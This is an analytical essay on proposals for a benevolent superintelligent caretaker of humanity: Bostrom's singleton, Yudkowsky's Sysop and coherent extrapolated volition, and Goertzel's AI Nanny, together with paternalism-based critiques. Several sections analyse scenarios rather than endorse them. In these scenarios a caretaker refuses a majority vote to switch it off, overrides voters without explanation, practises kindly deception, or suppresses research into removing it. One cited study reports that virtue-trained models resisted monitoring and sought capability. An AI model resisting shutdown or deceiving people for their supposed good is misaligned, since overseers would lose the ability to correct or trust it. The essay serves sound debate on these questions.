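# Proposals for a Benevolent Superintelligent Caretaker of Humanity, and Their Critics

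## What a caretaker superintelligence would be

A caretaker superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system, far more capable than any person or institution, that holds decisive power over human affairs and uses it for what it judges to be good for humanity. People who have proposed building something like this include the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Geoffrey Hinton. Some of the proposed systems would govern, one would mostly protect people, and one would care for them roughly as a mother cares for a baby. Novelists had the idea earlier, and the best-known fictional caretakers are the Minds, the machines that run a rich interstellar society called the Culture in Iain M. Banks's novels. Critics object that people under such a machine would live as pets, that nobody consented to its rule, that being looked after makes people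 weak, and that a life under care loses its dignity and purpose.

Nobody has built a caretaker superintelligence. Most of the terms used to discuss the idea come from a small literature on the long-term future of AI, and some of them are misleading.

### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every intellectual domain, so AlphaGo, which beats everyone at one board game, does not count. This definition is close to Bostrom's, which *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, quotes and calls fuzzy. The criticism is fair, since the definition doesn't specify which humans the AI has to beat. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a high bar, under which a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010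 technology, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

They also insist that such a system would not know everything or be able to do everything, because physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence. A caretaker could misread a person or get a forecast wrong, and the disagreement over whether to trust one is partly about how often it would make such mistakes.

An AI is aligned when it has the goals and values that its makers, or humanity, intended it to have. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates this from the control problem in the narrow sense, which is how people could stay in charge of a superintelligent system. Under most caretaker proposals, people would give up some or all of that control and rely on alignment. This can fail without any malice, since a caretaker by definition pursues what *it takes to be* human good. The stock example is King Midas,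 who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and had his wish granted literally.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom allows for an enormous variety of independent agents within a singleton, and he thinks a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life while enforcing a few background conditions such as security. So a caretaker need not intervene often, but unlike an adviser, which everyone can safely ignore, it needs decisive power over something important.

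### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Many people first think that a superintelligence should remain a servant. Bostrom considers that idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, describes the types of AI he distinguishes. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world toward broad, possibly very long-range goals. A caretaker is a sovereign with a great deal of power and a benevolent aim. Most sovereigns would be more ordinary. According to the guide, an AI that held an office job and made its own decisions would qualify, as would an artificial human being.

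The types overlap in practice. Anyone who asks an oracle for step-by-step instructions and follows them has used it as a genie. Similarly, an oracle whose advice every government took on every matter would in effect be governing.

*Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, a reference site from Yudkowsky's circle, gives one argument against building a genie: its users face temptation for as long as they use it, whereas a sovereign's developers face it chiefly during development, before they have special power over others. But the page also acknowledges that a sovereign may be impossibly hard to build safely, while a genie might only be "insanely difficult".

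The other answer is that human supervision may be less useful than it looks. A genie could describe its plan and ask for approval, but it could not describe everything the plan would change, so it would have to choose which details to mention. *Superintelligence 15* observes that a machine with a mistaken idea of what people value would not know which details would alarm them. Supervision is also slow, and supervised AIs may lose out to unsupervised ones. These are decent reasons to doubt genies but poor reasons to trust sovereigns, because a sovereign with the same mistaken idea would carry out its plan without showing it to anyone.

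### Why anyone would want one

The case for a caretaker usually starts from the dangers of a world without one. Bostrom lists problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. States may race to build weapons that could end in extinction, and the race is costly even if no war follows. A single state or clique may get a decisive technology first and use it against everyone else. Settlers may use up the resources of space in a rush to claim them. Such problems are hard because they can arise even if nobody wants the outcome. Each government arms because the others do, and an agency above all of them could stop the race.

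He acknowledges the danger. When a single state goes bad, its rivals can overtake it or intervene, its people can leave, and its neighbours offer an example of something better. A bad singleton would have no rivals or neighbours, and with good enough surveillance and mind control it might last for ever. The argument also favours any good singleton, including a world republic, so the case for a machine needs further premises.

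One argument for building a caretaker superintelligence is that somebody will build a superintelligence regardless. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, argues that well-funded developers with dubious goals will press on more or less unhindered, so developers with kinder intentions should not hold back too much. But nearly every developer in a race believes its own intentions are the kinder ones. Van Belle also thinks that a superintelligence's moral code will probably develop away from whatever its makers instilled, perhaps dramatically. That weakens his argument further, because it would then matter less who builds one first.

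The other premise is that people could not keep control of much smarter machines anyway. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, points out that licensing, liability and sanctions presume that someone can enforce them. A superintelligence might foresee and neutralise every attempt to limit it, or manipulate people into letting it go. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) bases a similar doubt on signs of autonomy and deception in present language models, and recommends that people raise AI as good parents raise children, loosening control as it matures. Someone who accepts the premise may well conclude that people should choose their successor in power while they still can, through a handover, a deliberate transfer of control to an AI they believe is aligned.

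This is probably the most persuasive of the reasons, but it also counts against a caretaker. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that once an unaligned superintelligence is switched on, nobody could regain control of it or change its goals. If so, people could not correct a bad caretaker either.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) accepts that human control is not a permanent solution but reaches a more cautious conclusion. In its model, AI systems sometimes fail, and people tend to restore the ones that treat them well. This gives AI systems an incentive to treat people well only while they need people to restore them. A sufficiently autonomous AI population could keep expanding while humanity declined, so the paper calls for institutions that keep some influence over which AIs reproduce. A caretaker powerful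 enough to need no human help would not have that incentive. An evolutionary model may not fit a single machine whose designers fixed its goals, and perhaps those goals would hold without any such incentive, but the outcome would then depend entirely on the designers.

### Overriding a choice and shaping the chooser

Even if the designers succeed in building a machine that means well and is usually right, critics can still object that it is paternalistic. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, describes paternalism as acting for another person's good without that person's consent, as parents do for children, so the aim is benevolent but the means are coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives a more exact analysis, in which one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and only because it believes that this will improve the other's welfare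 or promote their interests, values or good.

Paternalists disagree about how far they may go, and two of their disagreements matter for a caretaker. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so the people nearby cannot warn him. A *soft* paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A *hard* paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even if he knows. Paternalists also disagree about whether they may override people's ends or only the means people choose. A *weak* paternalist would force a seatbelt on someone who cares more about safety than convenience, because going without defeats that person's own aim. A *strong* paternalist would force a helmet on a motorcyclist who prefers the wind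 in her hair, because the strong paternalist thinks the preference itself is mistaken.

In all these cases, somebody overrides what somebody else wants. A superintelligence could also change what people want. A mild version of this is the nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers people without removing any option, such as a canteen putting fruit at eye level. Advocates of nudging say that they steer people only toward ends those people already hold, but a caretaker would not have to stop there. A machine that taught children, chose entertainment and talked with everybody every day could ensure that hardly anyone wanted the things it would otherwise have had to forbid.

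A motorcyclist who is forced to wear a helmet knows it, and she can resent the rule, argue against it and campaign to change it. If a caretaker instead shapes the person making the choices, she never becomes someone who would object.

Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, counts manipulation as interference, which seems right, and distinguishes kinds of paternalism by whose standard the paternalist applies. A rider, paralysed in a fall, asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his condition. A hospital intern who wants to refuse his request because of the man's own deeper values is being an *internal* paternalist. A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion mistaken applies an *external* standard. Ben-Moshe holds that internal paternalism is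 easier to justify, and a superintelligence might be very good at it. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that acts on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, roughly applies the internal standard to the whole species. But that standard protects people only if their values formed before the paternalist arrived. A caretaker that had shaped people from infancy could consult their deeper values carefully and find that they agreed with it because it had instilled those values.

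### Five questions about any caretaker

Two machines could therefore both be benevolent and still leave people in very different positions. Five questions help identify the differences.

1. Where do its values come from? They might come from its makers, from what people now want, from what people would want on reflection, or from the machine's own moral reasoning.
2. What may it forbid? One caretaker might only stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, and another might also stop them from smoking.
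3. What can people refuse? This covers what the caretaker does for people or to them, such as medicine, advice, company or a place in its society. Someone might be free to do almost anything except be left alone.
4. Can anyone remove it? Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* describes the autonomous type of AI as one "intended to neither require nor accept further direction", which sounds like a no. The answer matters to philosophers who object to domination, meaning subjection to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used.
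5. Does its rule end? A caretaker might have a fixed term, or step down once people are ready, or stay for good. One that nobody can remove might still retire, and whether it would may depend entirely on its own judgement.

### Two test situations

Designs that sound alike in general terms often differ in what the machine would do in a particular case. Two cases are enough to distinguish most of them. Where a designer didn't say what the machine would do, readers have to infer it from the goals and powers the design gives it.

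In the first, a climber wants to attempt a mountain that kills 1 in 50 of those who try. She is an adult of sound mind, she knows the risk, and nobody depends on her. The caretaker could easily stop her. It cannot give her a better estimate of her chances, and it cannot make the climb safe without turning it into one she does not want.

A soft paternalist would check that the climber understands the odds and then let her go. A weak one might make her take a better rope, since she wants to come back alive. A strong one might keep her off the mountain for good. A nudging caretaker would leave the path open but make a safer peak look more attractive, and a shaping one would have steered her toward a different interest, such as the cello, years earlier. Unlike a worried friend's decision, the caretaker's is in effect a policy. If 10,000 people a year want to make the attempt, allowing it means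 accepting about 200 deaths a year, so the pull toward forbidding it is much stronger than it would be for a friend.

In the second situation, a large majority of humanity votes to switch the caretaker off. The vote is honest, and the voters have heard the arguments. The caretaker can refuse, and it expects disaster if it obeys, such as a war fought with weapons it has been keeping from everyone.

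This case is harder than the climber's. The disaster would also kill the minority who voted to keep the machine and the children who had no vote, so a refusal would protect some people from the choices of others, as ordinary governments do, and would not be pure paternalism. But the evidence for the disaster is a forecast by the machine that the voters want to remove.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) takes that last point seriously. Its proposal to give AI systems an engineered worldview called Simulation Theology is eccentric, but its answers to both situations are unusually clear. The AI would put respect for a person's choice above the preservation of life, so it would let the climber go. The worldview also gives the AI a stake in its own continued running, so of all its judgements, the judgement that a shutdown would harm humanity is the most exposed to self-serving bias.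 The AI should therefore accept legitimate decisions to switch it off, and accept by default where legitimacy is unclear, though it may object openly. An AI under such tight limits may no longer be a caretaker, and looks more like a conscientious genie.

A little experimental evidence bears on whether a good machine would take this view. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models on different written constitutions. One described a virtuous Aristotelian agent with autonomy, self-worth and a concern for justice. Another described a subordinate agent and drew on Aristotle's account of the natural slave. With more virtue training, the models endorsed and displayed more behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as resisting constant monitoring, standing their ground and seeking more capability. Models trained on the subordinate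 constitution did so least.

These were present-day models, some of them small. One of the sample prompts concerned a human overseer who shuts the AI down *without justification*, and a vote by most of humanity is not obviously unjustified. A virtuous machine might accept the vote but resist the lone overseer. Still, the result gives some reason to think that making a machine good could also make it harder to switch off. The subordinate models, however, were the most willing to help users with harmful requests.

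## Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's designs for a benevolent sovereign

Eliezer Yudkowsky published two designs for a benevolent sovereign. In the 2001 design, the machine enforces a few rules and otherwise does what people ask. In the 2004 design, it works out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and acts on the answer. Bostrom tentatively leaned toward the 2004 design in *Superintelligence*, and most of the later criticism concerns that design.

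### The Sysop

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) expected a friendly superintelligence to become a "Sysop", a system operator for the solar system. He described it as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would manage all the matter around the sun much as an operating system manages a computer's memory, sharing it out among programs and stopping one program from overwriting another. People could ask it for anything that broke none of its rules, even to become superintelligent themselves. It would refuse to kill someone, give anyone more than their share of the solar system's resources, or upload people (move their minds onto computers) against their will.

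Most people would seldom notice the AI that Yudkowsky imagined. In his example, a man who hated any appearance of interference could do anything he wanted with the matter he controlled until he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house. At that point he would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he argued that an all-powerful machine need not meddle. The night-watchman AI of the 2026 handover debate has a similar role.

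Yudkowsky's argument for having only one such system starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in separate communities called polises. He asked why that world would stay peaceful. If attack beats defence at the limits of technology, and many superintelligences each run a territory, one of them will eventually become an aggressor. If defence beats attack, a ruling class could create and torture trillions of conscious beings behind walls that nobody can break, a case he called the "hell polis". In this argument, a single system underlying all the territories would prevent both outcomes.

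The hell polis is the stronger half of this argument. Treaties might restrain aggressors, but no treaty helps people whom nobody outside can reach. The example also shows that the Sysop would have to watch people constantly, even while leaving them free to do nearly anything. If someone can build a mind that suffers on a home computer, the Sysop must monitor home computers. Yudkowsky accepted this, and wrote that the Sysop would keep a presence even on an Earth left to people who wanted to live without advanced technology, though he hoped it would be unobtrusive.

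Yudkowsky's Sysop was a prediction about what a friendly AI would decide, not a choice for its programmers to make. He thought the decision should depend on facts, so an AI that found no danger of aggressors or hell polises would have no reason to become a Sysop. He treated even the claim that no single entity can be trusted with power as a factual claim for the AI to check. He believed that humans abuse power because evolution rewarded those who did, and that a designed mind need not share this tendency. He may be right about evolution, but his approach would leave the AI to judge its own trustworthiness.

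The Sysop would not interfere with the climber from the first test situation, since she consents to the risk and endangers nobody else. How it would respond to the vote to switch it off is less clear. Nothing in the design makes a majority vote binding. The Sysop would weigh the voters' dislike of living under it against the suffering of people in hell polises.

### Letting the AI find the values

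A short list of principles is a bad source for the Sysop's rules. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, pointed out that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. He imagined human values as a sum of 245 components, of which a programmer manages to copy only the first ten. The AI would then completely disregard the other 235, and might, for example, keep everyone from harm while sacrificing their liberty. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, compares a near miss in specifying values to a phone number with one wrong digit, but adds that people dispute how fragile values are.

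Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for giving an AI a way to find the right values instead of a list of them. For example, its makers might direct the AI to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions (Pablo, *Indirect normativity*). Bostrom proposes this because people may not know what they truly want or what is right, and a superintelligence would be better placed to find out.

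Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known method of this kind. Bostrom also considered telling the AI to do what is morally right, but the right thing might turn out to be terrible for humanity. He discussed a compromise in which the AI would choose only among morally permissible actions, guided by humanity's extrapolated wishes.

### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

CEV depends on the difference between what people decide and what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. His decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. An assistant who knows this and silently hands him box A follows his request but doesn't help him get the diamond.

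The AI would begin with the people alive when it starts, and the programmers' wishes would count for no more than anyone else's. In principle it would model each mind in enough detail to predict how that person would change, but Yudkowsky thought predictions about whole populations might be enough in practice. For instance, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition on reflection. He worried that a very detailed model of a person might be a conscious person, and that banning such models might bias the results.

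The AI would then work out what these people would want if they "knew more" and "thought faster". Fred would pick box B if he had the right facts, and someone with an extra week to think would find a simpler way to reach a banana than the ropes and sticks he had planned to use. The AI would also ask what they would want if they "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI can see that Fred's real motive is hatred, that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified at the plan, so it would conclude that Fred's volition does not include the murder. Finally, the AI would model people as having "grown up farther together", because they change through living and arguing with one another.

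Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the actual person, who would readily agree at short distance, need long education and argument at medium distance, and find the wish incomprehensible at long distance. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when a wish depends on choices the person hasn't made yet. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as with someone who won't want a banana if he gets one and will complain if he doesn't.

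When people's wishes diverge, the AI would weigh how strong and clear they are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. While humanity's course is undecided, the AI would keep options open and wait. It would need much more agreement to steer people toward something specific than to keep them away from something bad. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop visibly and harmlessly rather than guess.

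The AI would first use the result to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky called CEV an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure that determines what humanity would want in its place. The replacement might be a better procedure, a constitution or a god. If humanity would want nothing in its place, the AI would shut itself down. He also sketched how CEV could govern for a while and give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". It would set a few background rules that work like laws of nature and that people could learn in a reasonable time, without managing the details of anyone's life.

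When Yudkowsky drafted the essay, he failed to distinguish CEV's role as a starting procedure from its role as a temporary government. He noticed this two days later and decided that his rules for weighing agreement belonged mainly to the temporary government. The starting procedure might need to let a strong enough majority rewrite everything, since otherwise the programmers' first attempt would be too hard to change. CEV therefore has no fixed threshold of agreement.

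### Three villagers and a marsh

Ana, Ben and Cora live beside a marsh in a village where fever is common. Ana wants to drain the marsh because she thinks its bad air killed her son. Ben fishes there and wants to leave it alone. Cora wants to drain it because she hates Ben, but she tells everyone, including herself, that she is worried about the fever. If they voted today, they would decide to drain the marsh by two votes to one.

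Suppose the AI knows that mosquitoes carry the fever, and that it can end the disease without touching the marsh. If Ana knew this, she would no longer want to drain the marsh. The real Ana would agree as soon as somebody explained, so the distance is short. A better-informed Ben would see that the fever threatens his daughters too, and would want it gone. Cora's case is harder. She believes that spite is a bad reason to ruin anyone, and she would like to be less bitter. The AI therefore models a Cora with less hatred, who is ashamed of the plan. The distance is at least medium, because the real Cora would angrily deny the whole account.

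All three extrapolated villagers want the fever to end, and none wants to drain the marsh. They disagree about a memorial to Ana's son at the water's edge. Ana wants it, Ben wants nothing built near his nets, and Cora's view depends on whether she stays in the village, which she hasn't decided. The AI would end the fever and leave the villagers to argue about the memorial. Ana would be pleased when she found out. Cora, who was about to win a vote to drain the marsh, would lose it because her extrapolated self doesn't want the marsh drained.

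### Yudkowsky's aims and his doubts

Yudkowsky wanted the design to protect living people, humanity's future, and "humane nature", by which he meant what people wish they were. It should also allow for moral growth. Segregated buses were within living memory when he wrote, and he suspected that later generations would be just as appalled by some of what seemed normal then. The programmers should not hijack humanity's destiny or leave humanity wishing for eternity that they had chosen differently. He also wanted a procedure that counted everyone, to give people less reason to fight over who builds the first AI.

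Yudkowsky also wanted to keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny. People's present choices would carry some weight in the extrapolation, and more as people grew wiser, until their direct votes settled matters. He argued that humanity would never hand itself over to an external god. But until those votes were decisive, the AI would judge how far people's choices fell short of their volitions, and so when they were wise enough to decide for themselves.

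The vote to switch the machine off shows the difficulty. Yudkowsky thought a human helper must stop when Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because humans extrapolate badly and like to run other people's lives. He thought different precautions applied to an AI. Under CEV, the AI would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against it, but a vote by the actual people would not trigger this. The AI would estimate what the voters would want if they knew what it knew, and since it expects a disaster, it would probably conclude that they would want it to stay. Yudkowsky also thought a CEV that argued with people or displayed its reasoning would harm them, because they would stop working out their own philosophies. He thought it should "shut up and help", so the voters might be overruled without an explanation.

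CEV would probably leave the climber alone, since it is not meant to manage individual lives. But unlike the Sysop, it has no rule that protects her. The AI could stop her if the extrapolated wishes of the rest of humanity were strongly and clearly against such climbs.

Humans would have the most control before launch. The programmers could abandon the project at any time, but they could not adjust a running CEV to suit themselves. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. Bostrom similarly suggested asking an oracle to forecast what the sovereign would do. But a good future might look terrible to people today. An American of 1800 shown the year 2000 would have been horrified by much of it, and even most abolitionists would have been repelled by interracial marriage. A judge might prevent a catastrophe,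 but might also reject a change as good as the acceptance of interracial marriage.

When Yudkowsky proposed CEV in 2004, he wrote that he might scrap it entirely the following year and that he was unsure whether extrapolation would bring out the best in people. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restricts the proposal to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets. It recommends that nobody try CEV with their first advanced AI, which should have a limited task instead.

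*The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post, recalls a talk in about 2001 at which Yudkowsky proposed the Sysop to an audience of five, and contrasts it with his present campaign for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. His position has changed less than this contrast suggests. In 2004 he already thought choosing a good goal was easier than building an AI that would keep any goal without wiping out humanity, and he now thinks nobody is close to solving the harder problem.

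### Objections to extrapolating wishes

Cora's complaint is the most natural one, because she has to live with a decision the AI made by consulting somebody else. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) traces the problem to an assumption that an idealized, hypothetical state reflects human values more truly than the messy preferences people express now. *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled*, a forum comment, adds that the AI could be wrong about future values and would also influence them, so its forecast would partly make itself true. The comment proposes that people's actual present values should guide the AI, but concedes that this has many drawbacks.

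Yudkowsky felt this objection himself, writing in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. In 2004 he answered it by proposing that an extrapolated wish should have less power the further it is from people's present selves, so that distant selves could warn and forbid but could seldom command. For example, if there were an 80% chance that humanity's remote future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand, that would be a reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

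This works well for Ana, who would agree within minutes, and it limits how far the AI could push people toward an ideal alien to them. It is less reassuring for the climber, because paternalists mostly forbid things, and a design that makes it easier to forbid than to promote does little to limit that.

Another objection is that the outcome depends on the procedure. Suppose Ben's family once cheated Cora's out of some land, and she doesn't know it. If the AI gives its model of her this fact first, her dislike may become a conviction that Ben deserves to lose the marsh. If it reduces her hatred first, she may learn the same fact and not care. Yudkowsky knew that several different starting procedures might each lead to a result that endorsed itself, but commented "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That seems too relaxed, because people raised under one result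 might well call it nice and be horrified by another.

Some critics doubt that human values have anything to converge on. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further and denies that people build their various moralities on a shared human core. Yudkowsky argued that many quarrels rest on mistakes of fact, which better knowledge would remove. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi, add up. This is a guess about human psychology that nobody has a way to test. If it is wrong, CEV should fail safely, but the world would still have no caretaker and would still face the dangers that prompted the attempt.

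CEV might produce an answer that is coherent but ugly, so it matters whose volition counts. The procedure starts from the humans now alive. Chimpanzees and future generations count only so far as living people would want them to. Infants are a puzzle, because extrapolating a baby's mind in isolation might produce a strange super-infant instead of an adult. Yudkowsky also described a scenario, which he called a real possibility, in which only 20% of people care about fairness. The other 80% might then let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds, or might exclude the 20% from the procedure.

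Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure. He said that if he set down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also rejected giving each person a separate sphere ruled by that person's own volition, because a collective procedure can choose to become an individual one, but an individual one cannot change its own ground rules, so any error in them would be permanent.

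*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, criticises CEV for being "volitional all the way down". An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity would endorse some kindly deception. The paper proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish may override. It defends these standards because almost any set of goals requires them, but grants that this does not guarantee honesty and lawfulness. Where those two don't follow from the AI's goals, the builders have to insist on them, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. I still expect many people to prefer this approach, since they can sometimes catch a machine lying but cannot check what their idealized selves would say.

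The programmers also hold power because they choose the procedure. Yudkowsky conceded this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He tried to keep that power small. If the Last Judge rejected the first outcome, the programmers might try again with a modified procedure, but they would get at most three attempts in all. A choice among three options carries about 1.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of three), which by this count would be their whole deliberate influence over the future. The figure understates their influence because it leaves out the choice of which three procedures to try.

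Yudkowsky's main defence of his proposal is a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. He asks what advice he would give them, and what advice they would give an atheist in his position. Neither side can persuade the other to adopt its creed, but both could accept a procedure that extrapolates everyone's volition. They agree only on this procedure, since the programmers still expect it to lead everyone to Islam and Yudkowsky does not. *A theory of appropriateness* reads the story as one in which the two sides discover that they share a single extrapolated volition, which is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky makes.

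This is a respectable defence, because rivals often accept a common procedure on those terms, but it covers only people who are willing to have their convictions extrapolated. Yudkowsky says he can only lift his hands helplessly to anyone who holds that one particular morality should be the law. *Positive Alignment* avoids putting any group in his position by planning for many actors who pursue different goals. But a world of many powerful actors is the danger described in the Sysop argument, and supporters of *Positive Alignment* would need to explain what happens when one of those actors turns out to be dangerous.

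## Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel has worked since the 2000s to establish research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, an essay for *H+ Magazine*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a "mildly superhuman" machine, much less intelligent than Yudkowsky's caretaker, that would rule for up to 200 years and protect people from their own technology. In that time they could work out how to bring about a good *singularity*, the point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can predict what follows. He thought that CEV would require astounding breakthroughs, but that engineers could build a Nanny in a couple of decades if they really tried.

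In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Goertzel (2012) connected the Nanny to an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had suggested that if no singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason will be a "motivational defeater", meaning that humanity or human-level AI gives up trying to build anything vastly smarter. Goertzel replied that people might do this deliberately by building a Nanny. He also allowed for a Nanny that prevents the singularity permanently, which he had not wanted in his 2011 essay.

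Goertzel called his own proposal odious, but he thought government was odious too, and that people need government because the alternative is rule by armed gangs.

### What the Nanny would consist of

The 2011 essay describes a general class of systems through a list of features.

Goertzel's AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, about as far above people as people are above apes. It would be clever enough to spot dangerous projects but still predictable to its makers. When critics asked how it would notice somebody building a smarter rival, Goertzel told them to picture an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. But the chimps could not tell whether their supervisor meant well, or correct one who did not.

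The Nanny would run a worldwide surveillance system covering the internet and the physical world, so that it could find, for example, someone making a plague in a garage. It would act through a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. A person it misjudged could not hide from it and would probably lose the use of their car. Goertzel's list of robots includes teachers, so the Nanny could also shape what children grow up to want.

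*Limits on self-modification.* The Nanny would have a strong inhibition against changing its goals and another against rapidly changing its intelligence, since rapid change might cause the singularity it was meant to delay. The first inhibition would also preserve any mistake in the goals. The second permits slow growth, which adds up over two centuries. If some measure of the Nanny's ability rose by 2% a year, it would be about 52 times as high after 200 years.

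The Nanny would listen when "intelligent, thoughtful humans" suggested that it had misread its goals. This partly makes up for its inhibition against changing those goals, because it could still correct a wrong interpretation of them. Goertzel conceded that the Nanny might misread this instruction too. It would also decide who counts as thoughtful, and it would not have to act on their suggestions.

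The Nanny would prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. That covers competing AIs and engineered plagues, but on a plain reading it also covers strong encryption and research into how to switch the Nanny off.

The AI Nanny would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, housing and computers, which would make the long wait easier to accept.

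The Nanny would have a strong inhibition against any action whose result a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. *Nanny AI*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, refers instead to humanity's "extrapolated desires", which brings the design closer to CEV. Goertzel's wording depends on what actual people would think, so it gives them more say. However, it does nothing for minorities, and the Nanny would predict the majority's reaction without asking people. The Nanny might also influence that reaction. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making AGI safe, warn that a machine told to satisfy human preferences might alter people's brains to make them easier to satisfy.

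The Nanny could stop the climber from the first test situation. She accepts the risk but does not want to die, so it might well count her death as involuntary, and its robots could easily block the path. The brake on unpopular actions would protect her only if a strong majority cared about mountaineers' freedom.

In the second situation, a large majority votes to switch the Nanny off. On the simplest reading it should obey, because refusing would produce a result that most people opposed. But its inhibition against such results is strong, not absolute. The Nanny expects a war if it is switched off, and it might reason that people would oppose the war even more. Goertzel does not seem to have counted on an off switch. When critics asked him what would happen if somebody saw a fatal flaw just after the launch and nobody could undo it, he answered only "Oops."

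### The argument for building one

Goertzel rested his case on five premises:

1. People cannot in practice halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and to prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would very probably launch a good singularity.
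5. Permanent or very long limits on new technology are undesirable.

Goertzel concluded that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea. His premises don't quite support this conclusion. They are that the world is dangerous and that a Nanny is comparatively easy to build, but he also needs a Nanny to be less dangerous than the world without one. He knew he needed this comparison, and asked his critics for a realistic but less odious alternative.

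In *Chapter 8*, part of a longer essay against building AI to replace humans, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) denies that AGI is inevitable and proposes a way to prevent it. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, would also like people to keep postponing such machines until they are safe, but thinks the historical record suggests that nobody should rely on this. Goertzel was pessimistic because he thought that if the United States stopped, China and Russia would see an opportunity and press ahead.

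Goertzel accepted that somebody would have to install the Nanny either without asking everyone else or through closer cooperation between the great powers than exists today. But governments that could agree to put a machine in charge of the world could probably also agree to restrict a few kinds of research, which weakens the case for a Nanny. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, say that an agency able to enforce a worldwide AI ban would amount to a world government, and that building a Nanny may require one too. Goertzel could fairly reply that cooperation after a great scare may not last and that a Nanny would make it permanent, but this would mean that frightened people choose a ruler that is almost impossible to remove.

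The premise about rising destructive power is more solid. Goertzel asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists working with terrorists, first in the present and then after decades of progress. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) replies that the AI that helps someone design a plague could also help others design vaccines quickly, perhaps even a universal one. This weakens the premise but does not refute it, because a vaccine has to reach billions of people to protect them from an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

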